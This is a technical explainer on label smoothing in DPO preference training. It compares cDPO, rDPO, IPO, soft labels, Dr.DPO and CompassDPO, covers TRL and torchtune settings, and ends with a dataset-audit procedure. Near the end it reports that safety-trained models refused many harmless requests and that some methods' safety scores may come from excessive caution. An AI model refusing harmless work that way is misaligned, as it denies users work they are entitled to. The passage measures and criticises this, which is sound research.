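| ε | Target βh | Target h at β = 0.1 | Target h at β = 0.01 | Lowest possible loss |
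|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 | 460 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29 | 294 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 | 220 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 14 | 139 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4 | 41 | 0.673 |

For the length-normalised loss with β = 5, the target at ε = 0.1 is h_norm ≈ 0.44 per token.

Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, proposed this loss in a 2023 note and named it conservative DPO. Label smoothing is older and comes from training classifiers, where developers replace a target probability of 1 with something like 0.9 to prevent overconfidence. Chowdhury and colleagues point to earlier work that used the same formula to train reward models for RLHF.

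### The link to IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also aims for a finite margin. Its designers were concerned about what happens when preferences look certain. With one label per pair, the dataset records that annotators chose one response 100% of the time, and the DPO loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, whatever the value of β. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

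IPO loss = (βh − 1/2)²

The IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. At the same β, cDPO has the same target when ε is about 0.38. Typical values of ε are lower, so IPO's target margin is usually much smaller than cDPO's.

Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO and IPO in one family, generalised preference optimisation, in which the shape of a convex function determines how the loss restrains the policy. DPO's loss always falls as βh rises, but cDPO's extra term gives it a minimum. Far from that minimum the cDPO curve is nearly straight, and its weight stays between −ε and 1 − ε. IPO's curve keeps getting steeper away from its minimum, and its equivalent weight is 1 − 2βh, which is 9 at βh = −4. A pair with a swapped label and a strongly negative βh can therefore dominate an IPO batch much more than a cDPO batch.

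IPO's target also depends on how a program combines the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. In version 0.9.4 of TRL, according to Hugging Face, the IPO loss used their average, while DPO used their sum. With the average, the target of 5 at β = 0.1 applies per token, so for two responses of 300 tokens each the target is h = 1,500, which a normal run would never reach. β would have to be about 7 to bring the target down to h = 22.

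### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues instead look for a loss that can be computed from noisy labels and whose average over random label flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

Call the DPO loss on the true label L⁺ and the loss on its reverse L⁻. Suppose the new loss is a times the DPO loss on the given label plus b times the loss on the reversed label. The given label is right with probability 1 − ε, so the average is

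(1 − ε)(aL⁺ + bL⁻) + ε(aL⁻ + bL⁺)

This equals L⁺ only if the coefficients of L⁺ add up to 1 and those of L⁻ to 0:

(1 − ε)a + εb = 1
εa + (1 − ε)b = 0

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(βh) − ε L(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

The formula differs from cDPO's in the minus sign and the division by 1 − 2ε. It simplifies to

rDPO loss = L(βh) − εβh/(1 − 2ε)

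so where cDPO charges for a larger margin, rDPO gives a bonus.

For example, the pair with βh = 0.8 has a loss of 0.371 with the correct label and 1.171 with the labels swapped. The last column gives the average of these two losses when one label in ten is swapped.

| Loss, ε = 0.1 | Correct label | Swapped label | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.371 | 1.171 | 0.451 |
| cDPO | 0.451 | 1.091 | 0.515 |
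| rDPO | 0.271 | 1.271 | 0.371 |

Only rDPO's average loss matches the clean loss of 0.371. Plain DPO on noisy data has an average loss of 0.451, the same as the cDPO loss on the correct label, so cDPO has the same effect on average as swapping 10% of the labels. If the dataset already contains 10% errors, cDPO behaves as though it contained even more, while rDPO removes the errors' average effect.

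### How hard each loss pushes

rDPO's gradient weight is σ(−βh) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.1 it is always 0.125 higher than DPO's. The table gives the weights for a single pair.

| βh | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels therefore pushes the margin up harder than plain DPO does, including on swapped pairs. Its weight never falls below 0.125, so for a single pair the margin can grow and the loss can fall without limit. At βh = 4 the loss is already −0.48.

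The extra push makes sense for a group of pairs that the policy treats alike. We can see this by again taking ten such pairs, one of them swapped, and adding up their weights, with the swapped pair's weight counted as negative.

| βh in the correct direction | Ten clean labels, DPO | One swapped, DPO | One swapped, cDPO | One swapped, rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.52 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
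| 2.20 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.2 |

With one swapped label, the margin stops growing at βh = 2.20 under plain DPO and at 1.52 under cDPO, although it would have grown further with clean labels. rDPO matches the clean result at every margin because its higher weights exactly make up for the part of the useful push that the swapped pair cancels.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that these higher weights also make rDPO learn faster on average. With AdamW, this advantage is probably small at first, because when h = 0 for every pair, the gradients of cDPO, DPO and rDPO differ only by factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.25, which the optimiser largely cancels. The relative influence of swapped and correct pairs matters more. When the policy has reached βh = 2 in the correct direction, a swapped pair has 7.4 times the weight of a correct one under DPO, 41 times under cDPO and 4.1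 times under rDPO. cDPO therefore gives wrong labels less weight than DPO does in absolute terms, but more relative to correct labels. It mainly protects against wrong labels by limiting how far the policy can go in fitting any one pair.

rDPO has no such limit, and removing the average effect of errors has a price. For one pair, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss over random flips is βh · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε). At βh = 4 and ε = 0.1 this is 1.5, compared with a clean loss of 0.018. A large dataset averages out this noise. Under simplifying assumptions, including a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features and an SFT checkpoint that covers those features well, Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, but 25 times at ε = 0.4.

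The guarantee also requires the right ε. Suppose annotators really do split nine to one on some kind of pair and no labels are flipped. DPO would settle at βh = 2.2, but rDPO with ε = 0.1 would treat the minority votes as errors, and the margin would grow without limit. Setting cDPO's ε too high is usually a milder failure, because the policy stops at a smaller margin than it should. Chowdhury and colleagues knew the flip rate in their experiments with artificial flips, but a developer with real data has to estimate it.

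### Why smoothing differs from a lower learning rate or a different β

A lower learning rate also keeps margins small, but only because the run ends before they have grown. It slows learning on all pairs, but the loss still has no stopping point, so another epoch would increase the margins further. A higher β makes the weights shrink at smaller margins, but only cDPO makes them reach zero and change sign.

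In many runs, however, the margins never get near cDPO's target. In the earlier example of a run with β = 0.01 and a final margin of 50, the target at ε = 0.1 is 220. Smoothing lowers the typical weight from 0.50 to 0.40 at the start and from 0.38 to 0.28 at the end. This reduction is even enough that AdamW cancels most of it, so the policy would end up in nearly the same place. With β = 0.1, the target would be 22, and most pairs would be well past it at the same final margin of 50. Many of the best settings in the grid by Mahadik and colleagues had β = 0.01, where a modest ε may do very little.

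ε and β also overlap. A β of 0.1 with ε = 0.1 has the same target, h ≈ 22, as a β of 0.05 with ε = 0.25. Anyone who adds smoothing and sees an improvement could be seeing the benefit of a smaller margin, which a lower learning rate, a higher β or an earlier checkpoint might also have given. A fair comparison tunes the learning rate and β separately with and without smoothing.

Loss values aren't directly comparable between runs with different label smoothing, because the loss depends on ε as well as β. With ε = 0.1, an average cDPO loss of 0.33 means that nearly every pair is close to its target, while the same loss in plain DPO would mean that the model still had plenty to learn. A negative loss is normal in rDPO but indicates a bug in cDPO or plain DPO. The formulas for reward margin and pair accuracy don't include ε, so both metrics remain comparable between runs with the same β.

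### Soft labels

A single ε treats all labels as equally reliable. If several annotators judged each pair, the votes can replace it. Let p be the share of annotators who preferred the response marked as chosen. The loss is then

soft-label loss = −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

If p is the share of annotators who preferred the chosen response, using p as a soft label is cDPO with ε = 1 − p, set separately for each pair. Its target is βh = log(p/(1 − p)). The loss equals the average DPO loss over one copy of the pair for each vote, with the responses in the order that annotator preferred. If four annotators split three to one, three copies have one order and the fourth has the reverse. A developer can therefore use soft labels in a program that supports only plain DPO, but the program has to process each pair several times.

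When all five annotators agree, the target is still not finite, even though five people are too few to prove that nobody would disagree. Adding one imaginary vote to each side makes the target finite.

| Votes | Target h at β = 0.1 | Target h with one vote added to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 to 0 | No limit | 18 |

Plain DPO on the majority labels would treat all three rows alike. With soft labels, a tie is also useful, because its target of h = 0 trains the policy to keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model.

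Most datasets have only one label per pair, so varying ε between pairs requires another source of information. *RE-PO* infers the probability that each label is correct using an expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating these probabilities and updating the model. This in effect gives every pair its own ε. Such estimates could be more realistic than a single flip rate, because annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two responses are close in quality. But an estimate that depends on the policy can also assign a low probability to a correct label that the policy has yet to learn.

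### One setting name, several losses

Many programs have a setting called `label_smoothing`, but it does not always select the same loss. In PyTorch's torchtune library, it turns the ordinary DPO loss into cDPO. GitHub's *Add Conservative DPO, IPO, and KTO*, a proposed code change for another training library, does the same under the loss name `dpo`. The training library EasyDeL lists a loss called "Robust DPO with label smoothing", which could easily mean either cDPO or rDPO. The quickest way to tell them apart in code is by the sign between the two terms, since cDPO adds the reversed-label loss and rDPO subtracts it.

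TRL appears to have changed how it handles `label_smoothing`. In version 0.9.4, setting it with the default loss gave cDPO, and adding `loss_type="robust"` gave rDPO. In the current manual, Hugging Face describes the setting as applying only to rDPO and to EXO, a separate probability-matching method, and no longer lists cDPO among the losses. A developer who copies an old configuration may therefore be training with plain DPO while believing that smoothing is on.

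| Program and loss | Documented effect of `label_smoothing` |
|---|---|
| TRL 0.9.4, default | cDPO |
| TRL 0.9.4, `robust` | rDPO |
| TRL now, default (`sigmoid`) | None listed |
| TRL now, `robust` | rDPO, with values from 0 up to but not including 0.5 |
| TRL now, `exo_pair` | EXO's own smoothing, which must be above 0, with 0.001 recommended |
| torchtune, DPO loss | cDPO |

The code for the length-normalised loss that BrownianNotion (2026) proposed for TRL in *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer* has no smoothing term. TRL also inherits a setting called `label_smoothing_factor` from Hugging Face's general training program, where it smooths the target for each next token and has nothing to do with swapped preference labels.

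The sample configuration for the robust loss in Hugging Face's index of papers sets ε to 0.1 and the learning rate to 1e-3, following the original experiments. Copying that learning rate, which is a thousand times TRL's default, would probably ruin a full training run on a modern chat model.

Writing the losses out removes the ambiguity:

```python
given = -F.logsigmoid(beta * h)
reverse = -F.logsigmoid(-beta * h)

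dpo  = given
cdpo = (1 - eps) * given + eps * reverse
rdpo = ((1 - eps) * given - eps * reverse) / (1 - 2 * eps)
```

Here `eps` can be one number or, for soft labels with the cDPO formula, a separate value for each pair.

To find out which formula a program uses, a developer can run the first training step with `label_smoothing` at 0 and again at 0.1, using the same seed and batch, and compare the gradient norms before clipping. If the norm falls by 20%, the program uses cDPO. If it rises by 25%, the program uses rDPO. If it stays the same, the setting has no effect on the selected loss. The starting loss can't be used for this test because all three formulas give 0.693 when h = 0.

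## Does label smoothing help when annotators disagree?

In published tests, rDPO has usually done better than plain DPO, while cDPO has usually done worse. Both rDPO and cDPO need a value for the flip rate ε, which developers normally have to estimate from how often annotators disagree.

### From disagreement to a flip rate

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collect disagreement rates from earlier studies of human annotators, AI judges and reward models. They treat each rate as the share of wrong labels, which is accurate only if the comparison labels are always correct. The last column of the table is based instead on the assumption that both sets of labels have the same error rate.

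| Who gave the label | Dataset | Disagreement | ε if both sides err equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% | 0.11–0.25 |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% | 0.08–0.22 |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena (user votes) | 22–36% | 0.13–0.24 |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% | 0.13 |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% | 0.12–0.16 |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% | 0.16 |
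| Reward models | WebGPT (question answering) | 35% | 0.22 |

To get from disagreement to ε, suppose every pair has one right answer, and two annotators each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, the square root is √0.46 ≈ 0.68 and ε ≈ 0.16. With 63% agreement, it is √0.26 ≈ 0.51 and ε ≈ 0.25. The flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either annotator could have made the mistake.

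Confusing the two rates would have a large effect on rDPO, because its gradient weight exceeds DPO's by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.24 at ε = 0.16 and 0.59 at ε = 0.27.

### Why the conversion can mislead

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 84% of them prefer a brief answer and 16% prefer a detailed one, two annotators picked at random will agree 73% of the time. Labelling errors at a flip rate of 0.16 would produce the same agreement. Plain DPO can learn from such a split directly, but rDPO would treat the minority's votes as errors.

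Errors are also more common on hard pairs. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the easy half of a dataset and 35% of the hard half. Agreement is then 90.5% on the easy pairs and 54.5% on the hard ones, or 72.5% overall, which converts to ε ≈ 0.16, below the true average of 0.20. With cDPO, the right target for βh would be 2.94 on the easy pairs and 0.62 on the hard ones. A single ε of 0.20 sets the target at 1.39 for both, which is too low for the easy pairs and too high for the hard ones.

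AI judges cause a different problem, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. If a judge always picks the longer of two similar answers, a second run will pick the same ones, and the conversion gives ε = 0 however many labels are wrong. Smoothing does little about these errors, because the wrong labels are consistent with one another and the policy can learn "longer is better" as a general rule. Estimating ε for an AI-labelled dataset therefore requires labels from people, or at least from a judge with different biases.

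### How much noise harms plain DPO

Gao and colleagues measured the damage by adding errors to preference labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter T5 model wrote eight responses, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model, added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and ran DPO with β = 0.5. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the DPO model's response above the SFT model's.

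The experiments covered three kinds of error. The first flips labels completely at random. The second makes errors more likely when two responses have similar scores, as they might be for a human annotator. The third adds random noise to each response's score before comparing them, which imitates an imperfect reward model. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm on both Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues.

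When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the DPO model beat the SFT model more than half the time. With completely random labels, it did worse than the SFT model. At the error rates in the table above, DPO should therefore lose some of its benefit but still be worth running.

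Stronger regularisation did not help. Raising β generally didn't reduce the damage and sometimes made the results worse, and a higher dropout rate did significant harm. Gao and colleagues didn't test label smoothing, but a higher β limits the margin on correct and swapped pairs alike, as cDPO does, so the β result is a reason to be cautious about cDPO.

The amount of label noise a run can tolerate also depends on the data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that test a model's attitudes through answers of at most six tokens. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, in steps of five percentage points. They trained for two epochs with β = 0.1 and averaged the accuracy on held-out pairs over ten runs.

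They compared a desire to remove safety precautions with a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are bargains between parties who cannot communicate. Before training, the average distance between the model's internal representations of positive and negative examples was 5.1 for safety precautions and 18.3 for acausal trades. Accuracy on acausal trades held up to a higher flip rate than accuracy on safety precautions, which then declined steadily.

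This makes sense if correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. If the model treats 100 pairs as examples of the same rule and annotators mislabel each with probability 0.3, the expected number of wrong labels is 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a wrong majority is extremely unlikely. If the model groups only five pairs together, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. The model can group many pairs together when the distinction is clear but not when it is subtle.

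Robustness to flipped labels also depends on how well the model's representations separate the examples. Im and Li found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated them best and was the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worst on both. Their theory suggests that for poorly separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is about 2.2 times as many at ε = 0.16 and 4 times at ε = 0.25. The same factor appears in the theory for rDPO, so correcting the loss does not make noisy labels as informative as clean ones.

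These experiments measure how well a model ranks two given answers, which may not reflect the quality of its writing.

### The 2024 tests of cDPO and rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested smoothing on film reviews. They gave GPT-2-large, a model with under a billion parameters, the first 20 tokens of a review and generated four continuations. A sentiment classifier scored each one, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 pairs for training. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average sentiment score of new reviews during training, where higher is better. SLiC is a loss whose gradient for a pair is zero once βh reaches 1.

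| Updates | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched the clean result throughout. cDPO finished below plain DPO, although it was ahead at 400 updates, when DPO had a bad spell. The spread that Chowdhury and colleagues report is between generated reviews, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with another training seed.

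cDPO did badly here because it stops at too small a margin. Suppose the policy gives every pair in a group the same margin h, and 40% of the pairs have swapped labels. With β = 0.1, plain DPO stops at βh = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, or h ≈ 4. Using cDPO with ε = 0.4 is equivalent to swapping another 40% at random, which brings the effective flip rate to 48%. It stops at βh = log(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08, or h ≈ 0.8. A margin of 4 makes the odds of the better review nearly 60 times what they were under the reference model, but a margin of 0.8 only about doubles them. rDPO keeps increasing the margin as if the labels were clean.

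The conditions were also ideal for rDPO because the errors were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and every pair had a clear right answer.

The same two corrections ranked differently when Chowdhury and colleagues used them to train a reward model for PPO. The final scores were 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with the conservative version and 0.94 with the robust one. Perhaps smoothing does less harm in a reward model because the model can still rank the reviews correctly when its scores are smaller. Good results from smoothing a reward model are therefore weak evidence that cDPO works.

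The second test used Anthropic's dialogue data with no added errors. The table shows each method's percentage improvement over the SFT model in win rate against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Policy | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The three losses rank in the same order for both models, but the setup favours rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε with rDPO and picked 0.1, which had the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then used 0.1 for cDPO without a separate search. They also used one learning rate, 1e-3, for all three losses, although each may work best at a different rate.

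The best ε was also lower than the likely error rate. Im and Li cite estimates that 25 to 30% of the labels in this dataset are wrong. The ε that works best in training is therefore not necessarily a good estimate of the error rate. A value below the true rate leaves some of the bias in place but adds less noise to the loss.

### The 2026 tests with 10 to 30% flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *CompassDPO*, which also introduces their method of that name. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 26,900 pairs labelled for safety and flipped up to 30% of the labels. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen one. The second is the percentage of responses that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe, so lower is better.

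| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.3 / 60.3 | 46.5 / 57.8 | 57.4 / 17.0 | 59.9 / 13.0 |
| 10% | 45.1 / 60.8 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 58.2 / 17.0 |
| 20% | 43.2 / 66.3 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 56.5 / 18.9 |
| 30% | 41.8 / 69.1 | 42.7 / 71.3 | 43.0 / 65.7 | 52.9 / 32.0 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that cDPO and rDPO slow the decline in performance caused by flipped labels. Their results barely support this for cDPO. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 30%, win rate fell by 2.6 points for cDPO and 2.4 for DPO, and the share of unsafe responses rose by 11.0 points for cDPO and 11.9 for DPO. With about 3,000 test comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence for rDPO is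 somewhat better, because its share of unsafe responses rose by only 7.9 points, although its win rate fell by 3.6.

Plain DPO also had only a small gain to lose in this test, since training on the original labels had raised the win rate only about three points above the SFT model's 41.1%.

The differences were much larger on three stronger models, which Liu and colleagues trained without added flips. The table shows win rates.

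| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 88.9 | 90.2 |

cDPO was nearly ten points below DPO on Llama-3-8B and eight below it on Qwen2.5-7B, while rDPO beat DPO on all three. On four other safety benchmarks, cDPO also had a higher average share of unsafe responses than DPO for every model. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 30.7% for cDPO, 22.9% for DPO and 4.0% for rDPO.

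### Correcting errors or pushing harder?

The two papers mostly agree on the ranking, which matches how strongly each loss increases the margin, from cDPO (least) to rDPO (most). Both papers use tests that reward large shifts in one direction. A sentiment classifier will rarely mark a film review down for being too positive, and a model that refuses every doubtful request will look very safe. rDPO may therefore do well on these tests partly because it moves the policy further, whether or not it corrects any errors.

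Refusals of harmless requests give some support to this explanation. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that sound risky but are harmless, and every preference-trained model refused many of them. Dr.DPO refused more than CompassDPO, which refused more than plain DPO. Dr.DPO and CompassDPO also had the highest safety scores, so some of their advantage may come from excessive caution.

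The learning rate might explain part of the difference too. Liu and colleagues used 5e-7 and β = 0.1 for every loss. A higher learning rate or a lower β would also have let plain DPO move further from the reference model, which might have closed much of the gap. Nobody seems to have published a test that tunes the learning rate and β separately for each of DPO, cDPO and rDPO.

cDPO's limit on the margin should be most useful when a run would otherwise go too far, for example over several epochs. It should be least useful in a short run where the policy has yet to learn the main preference. The dip in plain DPO at 400 updates on film reviews is a small example of the first situation, but there is little direct evidence from chat models.

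### Filtering and relabelling

Removing doubtful pairs can work better than changing the loss if the errors are concentrated in those pairs. Gao and colleagues used their reward model to calculate the confidence in each pair as σ(score difference), then dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half the data but gave consistent, significant improvements when pairs with close scores had more errors. It didn't help when labels were flipped completely at random, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate as before. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse.

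Filtering helped because it removed the pairs most likely to have the wrong label. In their setting for a 20% error rate on Reddit summaries, when errors depended on the score difference, a pair whose scores differed by 0.2 had the wrong label about 44% of the time. The rate fell to about 18% at the 0.8 threshold, where the scores differ by 1.39, and was lower still for pairs with larger differences.

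The results are optimistic, however, because the same reward model filtered the data, defined the correct labels and judged the final answers. In a real project, the filter would make its own mistakes. If it shared a bias with the annotators, such as a preference for long answers, filtering could strengthen that bias.

Using the training loss to find mislabelled pairs is riskier than using a separate reward model, because a high loss can mean either a wrong label or a useful pair that the policy has not learned yet. Liu and colleagues compared removing high-loss pairs from each batch with limiting their influence. Removing them made Llama-3.2-3B slightly safer but lowered its scores on general knowledge and conversation and made it refuse more harmless requests.

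CompassDPO also includes a mild form of relabelling. After the first 30% of training, it applies a mixture of the normal and reversed losses to a few of the pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels. This amounts to cDPO with a separate ε for each pair. Used alone, this relabelling gave a moderate improvement on Pythia-2.8B. Without the initial delay, it noticeably hurt performance, because an untrained policy's rankings don't distinguish wrong labels from pairs it has not learned.

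### Soft labels and robust losses

Soft labels based on several votes would address many of the problems with a single ε, since they allow for both real disagreement and differences in difficulty. But none of these experiments compares them with plain DPO, so the argument for them is only mathematical. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when the error rate differs between pairs, with the average rate replacing the single one. This suggests that varying ε between pairs may not change which response the policy learns to prefer, but it could still give better margins.

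Distributionally robust losses do not need an estimate of ε. Dr.DPO replaces the usual average over a batch with one that reduces the influence of high-loss pairs. With its extra setting β′ equal to 1, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the loss is

Dr.DPO loss = −log(mean of σ(βh) over the batch)

Apart from a factor shared by the whole batch, each pair's gradient weight is σ(βh) × σ(−βh).

| βh | DPO weight | Dr.DPO weight before the shared factor |
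|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Plain DPO gives a pair at βh = −4, which may have a swapped label, about ten times the weight of a pair the policy has already learned. Dr.DPO gives it about a fifth of the learned pair's weight, but also gives very little weight to correctly labelled pairs that the policy badly misranks.

Dr.DPO's loss depends on the batch, so gradient accumulation can change it. If a program computes the loss separately on micro-batches of one pair each, the formula reduces to −log σ(βh), which is plain DPO. CompassDPO also uses batch statistics, which Liu and colleagues warn may be less reliable when batches are very small.

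The large gains from Dr.DPO and CompassDPO may have little to do with the added label errors. On Pythia-2.8B, Dr.DPO beat plain DPO by 13.2 points with no added flips and by 11.1 points with 30% of labels flipped. CompassDPO's lead over plain DPO also narrowed, from 15.7 points to 13.3. If handling flipped labels were the main advantage, both leads should have grown.

The comparison between the two newer methods, CompassDPO and Dr.DPO, also needs caution. Liu and colleagues chose four of CompassDPO's settings using Pythia-2.8B's results on the test data, while the other methods used the settings recommended in their original papers. On that model, CompassDPO beat Dr.DPO by 2.5 points without added flips. Its lead on the other three models was 1.3 to 1.7 points, which is probably a better guide to what another user could expect.

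| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Little gain with flips on Pythia-2.8B, and usually worse than DPO elsewhere | Limits correct pairs as well as wrong ones |
| rDPO | Better than DPO in most tests | Needs ε and may gain partly by pushing harder |
| Filtering close pairs | Consistent gains when close pairs have more errors | Does nothing for random flips, and tested with an ideal filter |
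| Soft labels | Sound in theory | Needs several votes per pair |
| Dr.DPO | About 13 points above DPO on three of four models, and 10 on the fourth | More refusals, and depends on batch size |
| CompassDPO | 1.3 to 2.5 points above Dr.DPO | Settings chosen on test data |

### What published recipes do

Large published recipes appear to leave smoothing off, like the original DPO experiments and TRL's defaults. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes list a learning rate, β and batch size but no smoothing value, which most likely means zero. This is at most weak evidence against smoothing, because none of these developers seems to have published a test of it. But anyone who turns smoothing on is departing from the conditions in which the usual learning rates and β values worked.

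### Deciding for a particular dataset

Zero is the sensible starting value. The following procedure tests whether a different one is worth using.

1. **Audit a sample.** Pick 300 pairs at random and have two careful people judge each one without seeing the stored label. Show the responses in random order and allow ties. For AI-labelled data, also record which response is longer, to see whether the judge's errors favour length.

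2. **Estimate ε from the clear cases.** Suppose the two reviewers agree on a winner for 240 pairs, and the stored label differs on 36 of them. The raw rate is 36/240 = 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 20%. If about 3% of the reviewers' joint decisions are also wrong, the corrected estimate is (0.15 − 0.03)/(1 − 2 × 0.03) ≈ 0.13. The other 60 pairs are ties or real differences of opinion, so they should not count as errors.

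3. **Look for patterns.** If most errors come from one source or from close pairs, remove or relabel those pairs first, then estimate ε again. If the errors consistently favour longer answers, correct the labels or balance the lengths, because smoothing will not remove that bias.

4. **Check whether noise matters.** Flip another 10% of the training labels and repeat the plain DPO run. Starting from ε = 0.13, this raises the rate to about 0.20. If the results hardly change, removing the original errors would probably not help much either.

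5. **Give every loss the same search.** Compare plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO at the estimated ε, with the same number of learning rates and β values for each. Include at least one higher learning rate for plain DPO, to find out whether rDPO is winning only by moving the policy further. Take the best setting for each loss to the end of training, since smoothing has most of its effect once the margins are large.

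6. **Compare the results on clean data.** Use pair accuracy on audited pairs that were not in the training set, because the loss itself changes with ε. With 240 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 3 points, so only large differences will be clear. Benchmarks and sampled answers should decide the rest, including tests for excessive length and unnecessary refusals.

7. **Repeat the two best runs with another seed.** If smoothing's advantage is no larger than the difference between seeds, leave it at zero.
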